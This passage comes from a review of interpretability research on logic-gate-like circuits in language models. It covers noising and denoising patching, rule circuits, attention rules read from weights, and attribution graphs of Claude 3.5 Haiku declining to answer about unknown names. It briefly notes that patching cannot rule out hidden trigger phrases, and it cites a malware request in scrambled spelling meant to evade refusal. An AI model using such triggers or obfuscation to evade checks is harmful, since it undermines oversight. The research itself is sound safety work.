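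The second corollary is that the smallest faithful circuit and the smallest complete circuit can contain different edges. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's output when everything outside it is corrupted, and complete if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour. The smallest faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit contains every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate. In the refusal example, a circuit with only the hate-speech detector would be faithful on a prompt that meets both conditions, because it would reproduce the refusal, but it would be incomplete, because the model would still refuse without it.

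The combined method measures how much the output changes when it noises an edge and when it denoises the same edge, adds the two numbers, and keeps the edges with a large total. To label these edges, Chen and colleagues also run the noising and denoising searches separately. An edge counts as AND if only the noising search finds it, OR if only the denoising search does, and ADDER if both do.

They claim that any circuit can be represented as a combination of these gates, but none of the gates includes negation, which an inhibitory gate such as "A and not B" needs. Suppose the clean prompt has A on and B off. If the corrupted prompt has A off and B on, patching gives the same results as for an AND gate. If B is off in both prompts, patching doesn't change its activation and so can't detect the inhibition.

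They tested the method on GPT-2 small with three tasks:

- completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary"
- completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17
- completing "Many girls insulted" with "themselves"

Chen and colleagues used three search algorithms and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a circuit found with the combined method damaged performance more than removing a noising-only circuit of the same size, so the combined circuits were more complete. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. For the Mary and John task, pairs of 5,000-edge ACDC circuits differed on average by 127 more edges when the search used noising alone. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising-only ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mainly theoretical.

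The labels are less certain than the improvement in completeness. To check them, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges from each gate and found that removing one OR edge had little effect. But an edge is labeled OR because noising didn't select it, so this result is nearly true by construction. Their finding that ACDC circuits contain nearly equal numbers of AND and OR edges is also nearly true by construction, because they chose noising and denoising circuits of about equal size. If the sizes are exactly equal, the number of edges found only by noising must equal the number found only by denoising.

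The roles of the connected heads provide more independent evidence, because earlier researchers had worked out what many heads do in the Mary and John task. Chen and colleagues found that AND gates mostly connected heads with different roles, while OR gates mostly connected heads with the same role. For example, an induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, needed input both from heads that detect repeated tokens and from heads that carry information forward from the previous token. A later head, by contrast, could use any of several induction heads. We would expect this pattern if AND gates combine different steps of a computation and OR gates connect spare copies of one step, but the evidence comes from one task and one search algorithm.

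### Applying a rule stated in the prompt

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, studied how larger models apply rules such as these:

- Rules: K or M implies R. S implies T.
- Facts: K is true. M is false. S is true.
- Question: what is the truth value of R?

The model must first state the relevant fact, "K is true", then state the rule and conclude that R is true. If no rule settles the question, the correct answer is "undetermined", because a false premise doesn't make the conclusion of an implication false.

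The researchers tested Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B, with a few solved examples in each prompt. Mistral 7B solved about 70% of the problems with "or", and Gemma 2 9B solved about 83%. Gemma 2 27B solved 86% of a set that also included "and". The researchers focused on the first token of the answer, here "K", because the model must find the rule and the relevant fact before it can write this token.

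To locate the circuit, they changed the question from R to T, which changes the correct first token from "K" to "S". They then ran the model on the original prompt and patched in one head's activation from the changed prompt. The score is 0 if the model's preference between the two tokens stays the same and 1 if it switches completely. Because each prompt has its own correct answer, the patch both noises the circuit for "K" and denoises it for "S".

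In Gemma 2 9B, they identified 13 attention heads with four roles:

1. Four rule-locating heads find the rule that the question is about. The clearest example places over 85% of its attention on that rule's conclusion.
2. Three mover heads carry this information to the position where the answer begins.
3. Four fact-processing heads attend to the relevant facts.
4. Two decision heads attend to the letter that the answer should start with.

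Most MLPs scored below 0.1. The other two models have heads with the same four roles, though in the 27B model several fact-processing heads affect the output directly instead of through the decision heads.

In Mistral, patching heads one at a time only partly revealed a redundant group. Two rule-locating heads in layer 9 scored only slightly above zero when patched individually, but patching them together with two neighbouring heads gave a high score. Hong and colleagues suggest that when only one head in such a group is patched, the others can preserve the original answer, as in an OR gate.

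To test sufficiency, they let only the circuit's heads run normally and froze all the others at their activations from the prompt with the other question. In the table, 1 means the model prefers the correct token as strongly as usual, and −1 means it prefers the wrong one just as strongly.

| Heads running normally | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
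| Circuit without rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Circuit without mover heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| Circuit without fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Circuit without decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

The whole circuit almost completely restores the preference for the correct token, and removing any one of its four groups of heads eliminates most of that preference. The groups therefore combine roughly like the inputs of an AND gate. The fact-processing heads are a partial exception, because without them Gemma still has a slight preference for the correct token.

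The result shows that the 13 heads are sufficient to transmit the effect of changing the question, but not that they could solve the problem alone. The two prompts differ only in the question, so the frozen heads still carry correct information about the rules, the facts and the solved examples. The MLPs also run freely.

The experiments on the two smaller models also don't show that the circuit computes "or". A circuit that picked a true fact about a letter in the relevant rule would find the right first token whenever at least one premise was true, without using the word "or". The researchers replaced "or" with "and" only for the 27B model. They found additional heads that attend to these words and strongly affect the answer, but they describe their analysis of this model as partial.

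In the test problems for the smaller models, the premise of the simple rule (S in the example) was always true, so we also can't tell from these problems how the circuit would handle that rule if its premise were false.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in the weights

Hong and colleagues drew the letters at random, so the models can't have learned in training that K or M implies R. The models' weights contain a general procedure for finding and applying a rule, and the prompt supplies the rule. With LIMS, the prompt only has to meet the condition P, because the link from P to Q is in the model. We can distinguish these two cases by deleting the rule from the prompt. If Q still follows from P, the model doesn't need to get that link from the prompt.

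Disabling the rule-locating heads should interfere with many rules, so the damage wouldn't identify a circuit for any particular one. But for a rule stored in the weights, such as a learned refusal, researchers can look for components specific to P and Q. By swapping activations, they have found a head that gates refusals.

In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) extended this work to longer deductions that the model writes out step by step. Their prompts contain 8 to 18 rules and facts, again with random letters. They found that Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 4B and 8B, and Phi-4 were least certain when choosing a premise, deciding whether to add another premise, and choosing a rule. Deciding whether to add a premise matters for rules such as "if U and C, then V", where U alone isn't enough.

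They used denoising to find the heads that most increased the probability of the correct token at these points. Heads that read facts and rules tended to be in earlier layers than heads that made the choices. In Llama, restoring a single head raised the probability of the correct rule by more than 30 percentage points on average.

They then tested whether the selected heads, about 3% of the total, were necessary by setting their outputs to zero. Accuracy fell to nearly zero in all four models, from about 65% of steps correct in Qwen 3 8B and about 50% in Llama. Removing 3% of heads at random reduced accuracy much less. On two established tests of deduction, the models still wrote in the right format, but Phi-4's answers were no better than guessing.

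This is strong evidence that the models need these heads as a group, but it doesn't show that each head is necessary. The list may also be incomplete, because denoising one head at a time can miss heads that work only in combination. The heads also aren't specific to deduction. According to the paper's results section, removing them lowers scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, substantially more than removing random heads does, although the introduction describes the loss as slight.

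### What patched prompts can't show

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results apply only to the kind of prompts tested. Hong and colleagues used 60 problems in most of their experiments, but assigning five different letters already gives about 7.9 million possible problems. Still, if an effect appeared on all of 60 randomly drawn problems, we could be 95% confident that it occurs in at least 95% of problems generated in the same way, though we would learn nothing about other kinds of prompts.

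Suppose a gate we have identified as "A or B" is really "A or B or T", where T is a trigger phrase that appears in none of our prompts. Noising and denoising would give the same results for both gates. Adding more prompts could reveal the difference only if one of them contained T, and we cannot test every possible prompt. To rule out such a trigger, we would need a proof from the model's weights that holds for all inputs.

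## If-then rules extracted from the attention heads of GPT-2

Patching can only reveal conditions that occur in the test prompts. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) instead used the model's weights to extract if-then rules from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The rules connect sparse-autoencoder latents, which they call features. They illustrate this with the rule "[Canadian city] … speaks → English", which means that a latent for "English" becomes active if a Canadian city appears earlier in the text and the current word is "speaks".

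Interpreting a latent from the texts that activate it most tends to miss exceptions, because those texts won't contain a word that switches the latent off. The weights can reveal such a word even if nobody has thought to test it.

### From weights to scores

Let h_t be the residual stream at the current position t, and h_i the stream at position i, which is either earlier or the same. The head scores the relevance of position i by multiplying each stream by a matrix and taking the dot product:

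s_i = (W_Q h_t)·(W_K h_i)

Researchers call the first vector the query and the second the key. Replacing each stream with its sparse-autoencoder reconstruction, a sum of latent directions d multiplied by their activities f, gives one term for every pair of latents:

s_i ≈ Σ f_q(t) f_k(i) A(q, k), where A(q, k) = (W_Q d_q)·(W_K d_k)

The sum runs over all query latents q and key latents k. A(q, k) is the attention score of the pair. When this score is high, a position where q is active attends more to a position where k is active.

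The softmax function turns the relevance scores into weights:

a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j)

The head's output is y = Σ a_i W_V h_i. Friedman and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on y. One of its latents, with encoder vector u, has activity ReLU(u·y). Substituting the latents for h_i again gives

u·y ≈ Σ a_i f_k(i) V(k), where V(k) = u·(W_V d_k)

This sum runs over all positions i and key latents k. V(k) is the value score, which measures how strongly attending to k pushes the output latent up or down. We can calculate A and V without running the model on any text, although training the autoencoders did require text. (The formulas leave out the part of the stream that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and GPT-2's scaling and normalisation steps.)

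The signs of the scores give three kinds of rule:

- **Skip-gram rules.** A(q, k) is high and V(k) is positive, so the pattern "k … q" activates the output latent. The dots stand for any words in between.
- **Absence rules.** A(q, k′) is high but V(k′) is negative, so k′ draws attention and suppresses the output latent. Friedman and colleagues call k′ a distractor.
- **Counting rules.** Several positions compete for attention, and the result depends on how often each kind of key occurs.

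### How a distractor switches a latent off

Suppose that the current word is "speak", every active latent has an activity of 1, and the scores are as follows:

| Key | Attention score with "speak" | Value score for "English" |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3 | 2 |
| Montreal | 5 | −0.5 |
| any other token | 0 | 0 |

The text "In Canada, most people speak" has six tokens, counting the comma. In the softmax, "Canada" contributes exp(3) = 20.1 and the other five contribute 1 each. "Canada" therefore gets 20.1/25.1 = 80% of the attention, and the "English" latent has an activity of 0.80 × 2 = 1.60.

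In "In Montreal, Canada, most people speak", "Montreal" contributes exp(5) = 148.4 and gets 85% of the attention, leaving 11.5% for "Canada". The sum is now 0.115 × 2 − 0.85 × 0.5 = −0.20, which ReLU turns into zero, so the "English" latent is off even though "Canada" is still in the text.

Most of this drop comes from the lost attention. If the value score of "Montreal" were zero, the activity would still fall from 1.60 to 0.23.

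The same numbers also give a counting rule. If "Canada" occurs n times and "Montreal" m times, the sum has the same sign as

(20.1 × 2)n − (148.4 × 0.5)m = 40.2n − 74.2m

The latent is on whenever "Canada" appears more than about 1.85 times as often as "Montreal". One "Montreal" therefore keeps the latent off if "Canada" appears once, but a second "Canada" is narrowly enough to turn it on. So an absence rule doesn't necessarily mean that the latent is off whenever the excluded word appears.

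A head can also count occurrences of a single word. Suppose the first token in the text always has the same relevance score as each occurrence of "games", and everything else scores very low. One occurrence then gets 1/2 of the attention, two together get 2/3, and three get 3/4. An output latent with a threshold of 0.6 would switch on at the second occurrence.

### Choosing the pairs

The autoencoder for the stream has 24,576 latents, so each head has 604 million possible query-key pairs. To narrow these down for a given output latent, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 key latents with the highest value scores. For each key latent, they took the 100 query latents with the highest attention scores, which left 10,000 pairs.

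They ranked these pairs of latents in two ways. The weight-based ranking multiplies the attention score by the value score. It uses no text, so it can rank a pair highly even if the two latents never occur together.

The gradient-based ranking multiplies each attention score A(q, k) by a number m, which is normally 1, and calculates how fast the output latent's activity changes as m changes. It averages this over a small set of training texts. If k is active only at position i and the output latent is on, differentiating the softmax gives

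a_i (v_i − v̄) f_q(t) f_k(i) A(q, k)

where v_i is the total value at position i (the sum of f_k(i)V(k) over the latents active there) and v̄ is the average value over all positions, weighted by attention. This takes competition into account, since extra attention to a position helps only if its value is above the average.

For "Canada" in the first sentence, the gradient is 0.80 × (2 − 1.60) × 3 = 0.96. If its attention score were 10 instead of 3, the gradient would be 0.005, because "Canada" would already have nearly all the attention. Ranking pairs by gradient can therefore place the most important ones too low.

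Friedman and colleagues predict that the output latent is active if, for at least one of the selected pairs, q is active at the current position and k is active there or earlier. This rule works like an OR gate with up to 1,000 inputs, each of which is the output of an AND gate for one pair.

### How well the rules predict

The researchers trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 latents on the output of each of the 144 heads and randomly chose 100 latents per head. For each latent, they collected the texts on which it was most active and a random sample on which it was inactive. The main text reports 100 of each, divided between training and testing, while the appendix reports 150 of each, divided between training, validation and testing. Both descriptions leave 50 active and 50 inactive examples for the test.

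They conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of the latents well, but the abstract gives no cutoff for "well". More pairs generally gave better predictions. The gradient-based ranking had higher recall with fewer pairs, while the weight-based ranking had higher precision. Part of the difference in precision may come from the scoring, because a set of rules that never predicted "active" received a precision of 1.

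The simplest successful rule describes a latent in the first layer that activates on "then" after "If". A single key-query pair accounts for most of its behaviour. Another latent in the same head responds to text about cars. Its rule requires a longer list of pairs, which combine keys such as "vehicle" and "truck" with queries such as "cruise" and "accelerate".

In later layers, the F1 scores were generally lower and the descriptions needed more pairs. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder's latents may be poor units for describing these layers. Even a high F1 needs a baseline for comparison. With equal numbers of active and inactive examples, always predicting "active" gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

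The balanced test also makes the rules look more precise than they would be on ordinary text. If a set of rules detects 80% of active cases and wrongly predicts 20% of inactive ones, its precision on the balanced test is 80%. But if the latent is active at only 1% of positions in ordinary text, precision there falls to about 4%, because there are 99 inactive positions for every active one. The test provides little information about recall on weaker activations, because all its positive examples come from the strongest ones.

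### How common absence rules are

The paper gives four figures for absence rules, which measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| over a quarter | output latents in the first layer that have a distractor |
| over a third | latents with a skip-gram rule that also have a distractor, in a sentence about the first layer |
| a majority | latents with a skip-gram rule that also have a distractor, apparently across all layers |
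| 5 to 25% | texts containing a skip-gram pattern that also contain its distractor |

The first two figures are compatible if some latents in the first layer have no skip-gram rule. The third figure is higher because distractors become more common in later layers.

The first three figures come from the weights and rely on a test that is easy to pass. For each output latent, the researchers took the key with the highest value score and the query with the highest attention score for that key. They then checked whether any other key had both a higher attention score with that query and a negative value score. If four other keys have higher attention scores, and their value scores are equally likely to be positive or negative, there is a 94% chance that at least one of those value scores is negative. The majority figure therefore shows that a latent could often be suppressed, but doesn't measure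 how often this happens.

The evidence from texts is more direct. The output latent was less active on average when the distractor appeared with the skip-gram pattern. For the first layer, Friedman and colleagues also added one to four copies of the distractor word to the beginning of texts that matched the pattern. The more copies they added, the less active the latent became. Adding neutral words would be a useful control, since any extra word takes some attention and shifts the other words.

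One latent in the first layer is active at the end of web addresses, and its best pair is "://" followed by "com". In an address containing "twitter", it stays off. The scores are:

| Key | Attention score with "com" | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| twitter | 0.097 | −0.007 |

Because the value score of "twitter" is so close to zero, the token must suppress the latent almost entirely by taking attention away from "://", rather than through its own value. A key with a value score of exactly zero would have nearly the same effect, but it wouldn't be a distractor under the researchers' definition. The latent's apparent meaning, "web address", has a hidden exception, much as in feature absorption. The rules used for prediction contain no exceptions, so they would wrongly predict that the latent is active on a Twitter address.

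Friedman and colleagues found only a few counting rules and didn't estimate how common such rules are. In their main example, a latent in the first layer tends to be more active when "games" occurs several times in the text. This shows that the number of occurrences matters, but it doesn't establish a threshold.

### From a latent to the model's output

All these rules end at a latent in a head's output. The researchers didn't assign tokens to the output latents, so "→ English" in the Canadian example is an illustration and not something they extracted from GPT-2. The rules they extracted have the form "if …, then latent 94 of this head is active". To find out what the model does next, we would have to follow that latent through the later layers, or change it and see how the generated text changes.

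The conditions are easiest to read in the first layer, where the input latents correspond to tokens. In later layers, an input latent may itself depend on earlier rules, which leads to longer patterns such as "a … b … c". These patterns are incomplete because the method ignores the MLP blocks between the attention layers.

The relevance score adds up all the pairs of latents active at two positions, but the method also assumes that a single pair determines each interaction. The pair for "if" and "then" could raise the score while the pair for their positions lowers it because the words are far apart. The method also searches for key latents that have both a high value score and a high attention score, so it would miss a head that finds the previous word by its position and then responds to whether that word is an adjective.

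### Larger models

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculated attention scores from the weights of Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3.1 8B. They identified latents that, as queries, would give over 95% of their attention to ten keys in at least one head. They then set these latents to zero in real prompts. In at least 93% of pairs in each test, this changed the head's attention more than removing a comparison latent did.

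Liu and Deng also compared latent directions with the model's output vocabulary to predict which tokens each latent promotes. Removing latents with a clear group of related tokens changed the top token's score far more than removing comparison latents did. This method could supply the missing "→ English" step, but they don't combine it with attention and value scores to form rules.

Attention heads can also be described with programs. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) showed Claude Sonnet 4 each head's attention patterns and had it write a Python function to predict them from the text. With the best program in the library, the overlap between real and predicted attention averaged 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama 1.1B and 79% for Llama 3B.

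They then replaced some heads' attention patterns with programs, starting with the heads that the programs matched best. They could do this for 30 to 40% of heads without a significant loss on six question-answering tests. However, many well-matched heads in GPT-2 mainly attend to the first token. In TinyLlama, disabling the best-matched heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them did, until about a quarter of the heads had been disabled or replaced. The programs also specify only where a head attends, not what it does with the information. Because the programs come from observed patterns, they could easily miss exceptions.

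*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova et al., 2026) converts entire small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks into programs in RASP, a family of programming languages that can simulate a transformer's computations. It then uses interventions to find a small part of each program that is sufficient on its own. This often produced a simple program when the model had learned to handle inputs longer than those in training.

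In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) decomposed attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, one prompt at a time and connected them to the model's answers. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In one group of heads, the pair of latents for "yellow" and "banana" increases attention, while the pair for "red" and "banana" reduces it. In a second group, these effects are reversed.

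To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" latent and strengthened a "red" one in the query input to these heads, and the answer to the original question changed from "Yes" to "No". Here an interaction between latents affects the model's output, which the GPT-2 experiments didn't test. The same heads also distinguished a correct sum from an incorrect one, but the researchers don't yet know how many other properties the heads check.

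A decomposition for a few prompts may not give the right general rule. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied a head in the same model that attends from the last three digits of a year to the initial 1. The active latents suggested that it does so for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

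Luger and colleagues had more success with a head that finds the odd one out. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in the same country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other. This happens because the head's weights make a country's query point away from the keys of its own cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) and nearly perpendicular to those of foreign cities (0.01). The head's behaviour was less clear on ordinary text, and they think they have found only part of what it does.

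Neither of these studies of Haiku searches systematically for absence rules. Kamath and colleagues can see negative contributions to the scores but have to pick out the important ones by hand. Luger and colleagues examine one pair of positions at a time, so they can't detect a rule such as "attend to A if present, otherwise B". A head can implement this rule just by giving A a higher score than B. In GPT-2, "twitter" switches off a latent through the same competition for attention.

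## How Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer about unknown names

Claude 3.5 Haiku also seems to rely on suppression when someone asks it about a person. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, propose that the model declines to answer by default, and that a familiar name turns this default off. This is the inhibitory form of the toy gate, where P is "the name is familiar" and Q is declining. (The LIMS circuit for unanswerable questions works the other way round, because there the default is to answer.)

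The main example is Michael Batkin, a name that the model doesn't recognise. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it had no definitive record of him. A guess is reasonable in the first case, because sentences like this in the training data usually end with a sport. The model was then fine-tuned not to guess when it acts as an assistant, and the researchers looked for the circuit responsible.

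### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how parts of a model contributed to one output token on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build these graphs.

Since single neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers first train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. Its units, called features, are mostly off, like the latents of a sparse autoencoder. But a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation, whereas a transcoder predicts what an MLP will compute from its input. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, then

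a_ℓ = J(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Here a_ℓ lists the activities of the features at layer ℓ, ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output, and E and D are matrices. The function J sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each feature reads the stream at one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones, which shortens the paths through the graph. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features.

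Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which is only approximately right. In a smaller test model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. (The researchers had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident.)

To study a particular prompt, they add error terms that make up the remaining difference, and they fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original run. The replacement then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the input to any feature t is a plain sum over the earlier nodes s:

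input to t = Σ a_s w(s→t)

Each term is an edge in the graph. A feature with activity 2 and weight 1.5 contributes 3, and one with activity 2 and weight −2 takes away 4.

The full graph can have millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The researchers take the absolute values of the edges into each node and scale them to add up to one. The influence of a path is the product of its scaled edges, so a path with edges of 0.5 and 0.4 has an influence of 0.2. If M is the matrix of scaled edges, the influence over paths of every length is

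M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

Removing the nodes with little influence on the output typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining features by hand, mostly from the texts on which they are active, and group similar ones.

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which may work differently from the replacement model. To test it, researchers change a group of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

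### What the graph leaves out

Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph shows what information a head moved but not why it attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, where 1945 is option B. The graph traced the answer to a feature that is active on text following "(B)", but it didn't show how the model picked 1945 as the correct answer.

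Error terms have no inputs, so a path traced back to one stops there. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

A graph also covers only one prompt and shows only the features active on it. This is a particular problem for inhibitory gates. On a question about Michael Jordan, the features for declining matter because they are inactive, and inactive features don't appear in the graph by default. The researchers found them by comparing the Jordan prompt with the Batkin one.

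The transcoder's weights apply to every prompt, but using them instead doesn't solve the problem. Many pairs of features have large weights between them although they are never active together, and these weights never affect the model. Ameisen and colleagues filter them out by multiplying the weight from s to t by

E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

where E is the average over many texts. Suppose that s is a perfect inhibitor, so t is always off when s is on. Then a_s a_t is always zero, and the filter discards the connection however strong it is. They acknowledge that methods based on co-occurrence miss inhibition of this kind.

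Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are among the successes.

### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

On the Batkin prompt, a group of features related to sport pushes the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushes harder towards an apology. Features that respond to almost any dialogue between a user and the assistant activate the "can't answer" group directly, and "unknown name" features activate it further. The separate parts of Batkin's name and a general feature for first names activate the "unknown name" features, so any name seems to count as unknown unless something suppresses those features.

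On the Jordan prompt, features specific to Michael Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" group. Every feature in that group was off or weaker than on the Batkin prompt, and the model answered "Basketball".

The following numbers are invented, but they show how the parts fit together. Each column gives an edge into a "can't answer" feature, which is active if the total exceeds 1.5:

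| Prompt | Dialogue | Unknown name | Known answer | Total | "Can't answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin, in a chat | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | on |
| Batkin, as plain text | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | off |
| Jordan, in a chat | 3 | 0 | −4 | −1 | off |

This is McCulloch and Pitts's "A and not B" again, where A is "this is a dialogue" and B is "the answer is known". It would also explain the pickleball guess, since A is false when the model continues plain text.

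The interventions mostly support this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The second result is weaker, because these words only suggest uncertainty and the model didn't give its usual apology. The researchers also generally inhibited features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original values. This goes further than removing them, so it isn't a clean test of whether the features are necessary.

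One result that didn't fit was that activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt apparently wasn't enough to make the model decline. Strong inhibition from the "known answer" features could explain this, since adding 1 to Jordan's total in the table gives 0, which is still below the threshold. But strong enough activation would open the toy gate, and Lindsey and colleagues report that they generally needed strengths well above the features' normal activity to get interesting effects. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

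"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" doesn't report how reliably the circuit works. A few names can show that the circuit exists, but not what proportion of unfamiliar names the model declines to answer about, or how many familiar ones it wrongly declines to discuss.

### A familiar name and a missing fact

The gate responds to whether a name is familiar, not whether the model has the fact the user wants. Lindsey and colleagues use this difference to explain a confident false answer. They asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, Haiku answered that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

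On the Batson prompt, none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active. Activating them suppressed the "can't answer" features and made the model invent an answer, and stronger activation had a larger effect. On the Karpathy prompt, several of the same "known answer" and "known entity" features were already active, though more weakly than for Jordan. In the toy gate, half of Jordan's inhibition gives 3 − 2 = 1, which is below the threshold of 1.5, so "can't answer" stays off and the model guesses. When the researchers substantially inhibited the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Karpathy prompt, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined.

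So the gate misfires by detecting P when the condition that should matter is absent. Because the gate is inhibitory, this fault stops it from producing Q when it should, whereas an ordinary gate would produce Q when it shouldn't. The interventions are good evidence that the familiar-name features helped prevent an apology on this prompt, but they don't show that most hallucinations arise this way. Researchers could test this by asking for many obscure facts about famous people and checking whether the activity of these features predicts which questions the model answers falsely.

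### Earlier evidence from Gemma 2

The idea of a feature for familiar names came from work on open models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

They then ran sparse autoencoders on the activation at the last token of each name. The score of a latent for unknown names was

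s = (fraction of unknown names on which it is active) − (fraction of known names on which it is active)

They calculated this separately for the four types of name and ranked latents by their lowest score. A latent that scored 0.9 for players but 0.1 for songs would be ranked by the 0.1. The best latents were in the middle layers and worked for all four types. One was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

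To test the effect on behaviour, the researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Without any intervention, it declined some of them. Adding the direction of the "unknown" latent made it decline almost all of them, and adding the "known" direction made it decline slightly less often. The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations themselves, so these results may not reflect what the latents do at normal strength. In a better test, with no added vector, they changed the model's weights so that no component could write in the "unknown" direction, and the model declined far less often. The results for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

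Ferrando and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the base model, before it learned to decline, so fine-tuning seems to have connected an existing detector to a new behaviour. But the experiments don't establish that the gate is inhibitory, because they would give the same results if detecting an unknown name made the model decline. The evidence that declining is the default, and that familiar names switch it off, comes from Haiku.

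The Gemma experiments also showed an effect on attention, which the Haiku attribution graphs can't capture because they keep attention fixed. Certain heads in later layers retrieve facts by attending to the name, and they attended to it less when it was unknown. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even for known names, so the latent may both promote declining and make the fact harder to retrieve. This might also be why activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough in Haiku, if the researchers kept attention fixed in that experiment too.

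Ferrando and colleagues labelled whole names rather than single facts, so their "known" latent could misfire in the same way as Haiku's. They also looked for latents that separate right answers from wrong ones when the model answers. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, the best such latent was active on ordinary text about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Its AUROC was 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. The model therefore has some information about whether its answer will be wrong, but it often answers anyway.

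### Later results

Anthropic has released an open-source library for building attribution graphs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, has published replications and extensions of the method by researchers from five organisations. Anthropic's own examples, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, concern multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations. They show that others can use the method, but they don't test the known-name gate.

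*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) gives a reason not to assume that every model has such a gate. It describes a direction that perfectly separated invented names from real ones but made refusal words less likely, which pushed the model towards making up an answer. When asked for the capital of the invented country Norlandia, the model was about to repeat the start of the name, and a readout of its likely next token at layer 25 gave "Nor" a probability of about 99%. The rest of the activation, mostly this copying, was typically about 12 times as large as the part along the detection direction. This doesn't contradict the Gemma results because, as with any probe, a direction can detect unknown names without later layers using it to decline.

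Wrong answers may not have a feature of their own either. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports clear autoencoder features for refusals in Qwen3 1.7B, including one for the opening words and one for apologies. When the researchers searched for features that distinguish wrong answers from refusals, the top ones concerned formatting and attempting an answer, and were active on right and wrong answers alike. This fits the account of the Karpathy error, in which the model produces a plausible answer as usual once nothing stops it.

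A similar arrangement may exist for the question of whether researchers have inserted a concept into a model's activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes "gate" features associated with answering "no", which are active when nothing has been inserted and suppressed when something has. The link between these features and the model's more assertive replies is still a hypothesis.

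Declining for lack of knowledge may also share mechanisms with refusing a harmful request. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared the two using 213 matched sets of prompts. It found that both begin with a common commitment to refuse, and that features specific to each kind emerge sharply only in the final layers. If Haiku works the same way, some of its "can't answer" features might respond to more than missing knowledge, and changing them could affect other refusals.

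## From recognising a sensitive request to refusing it

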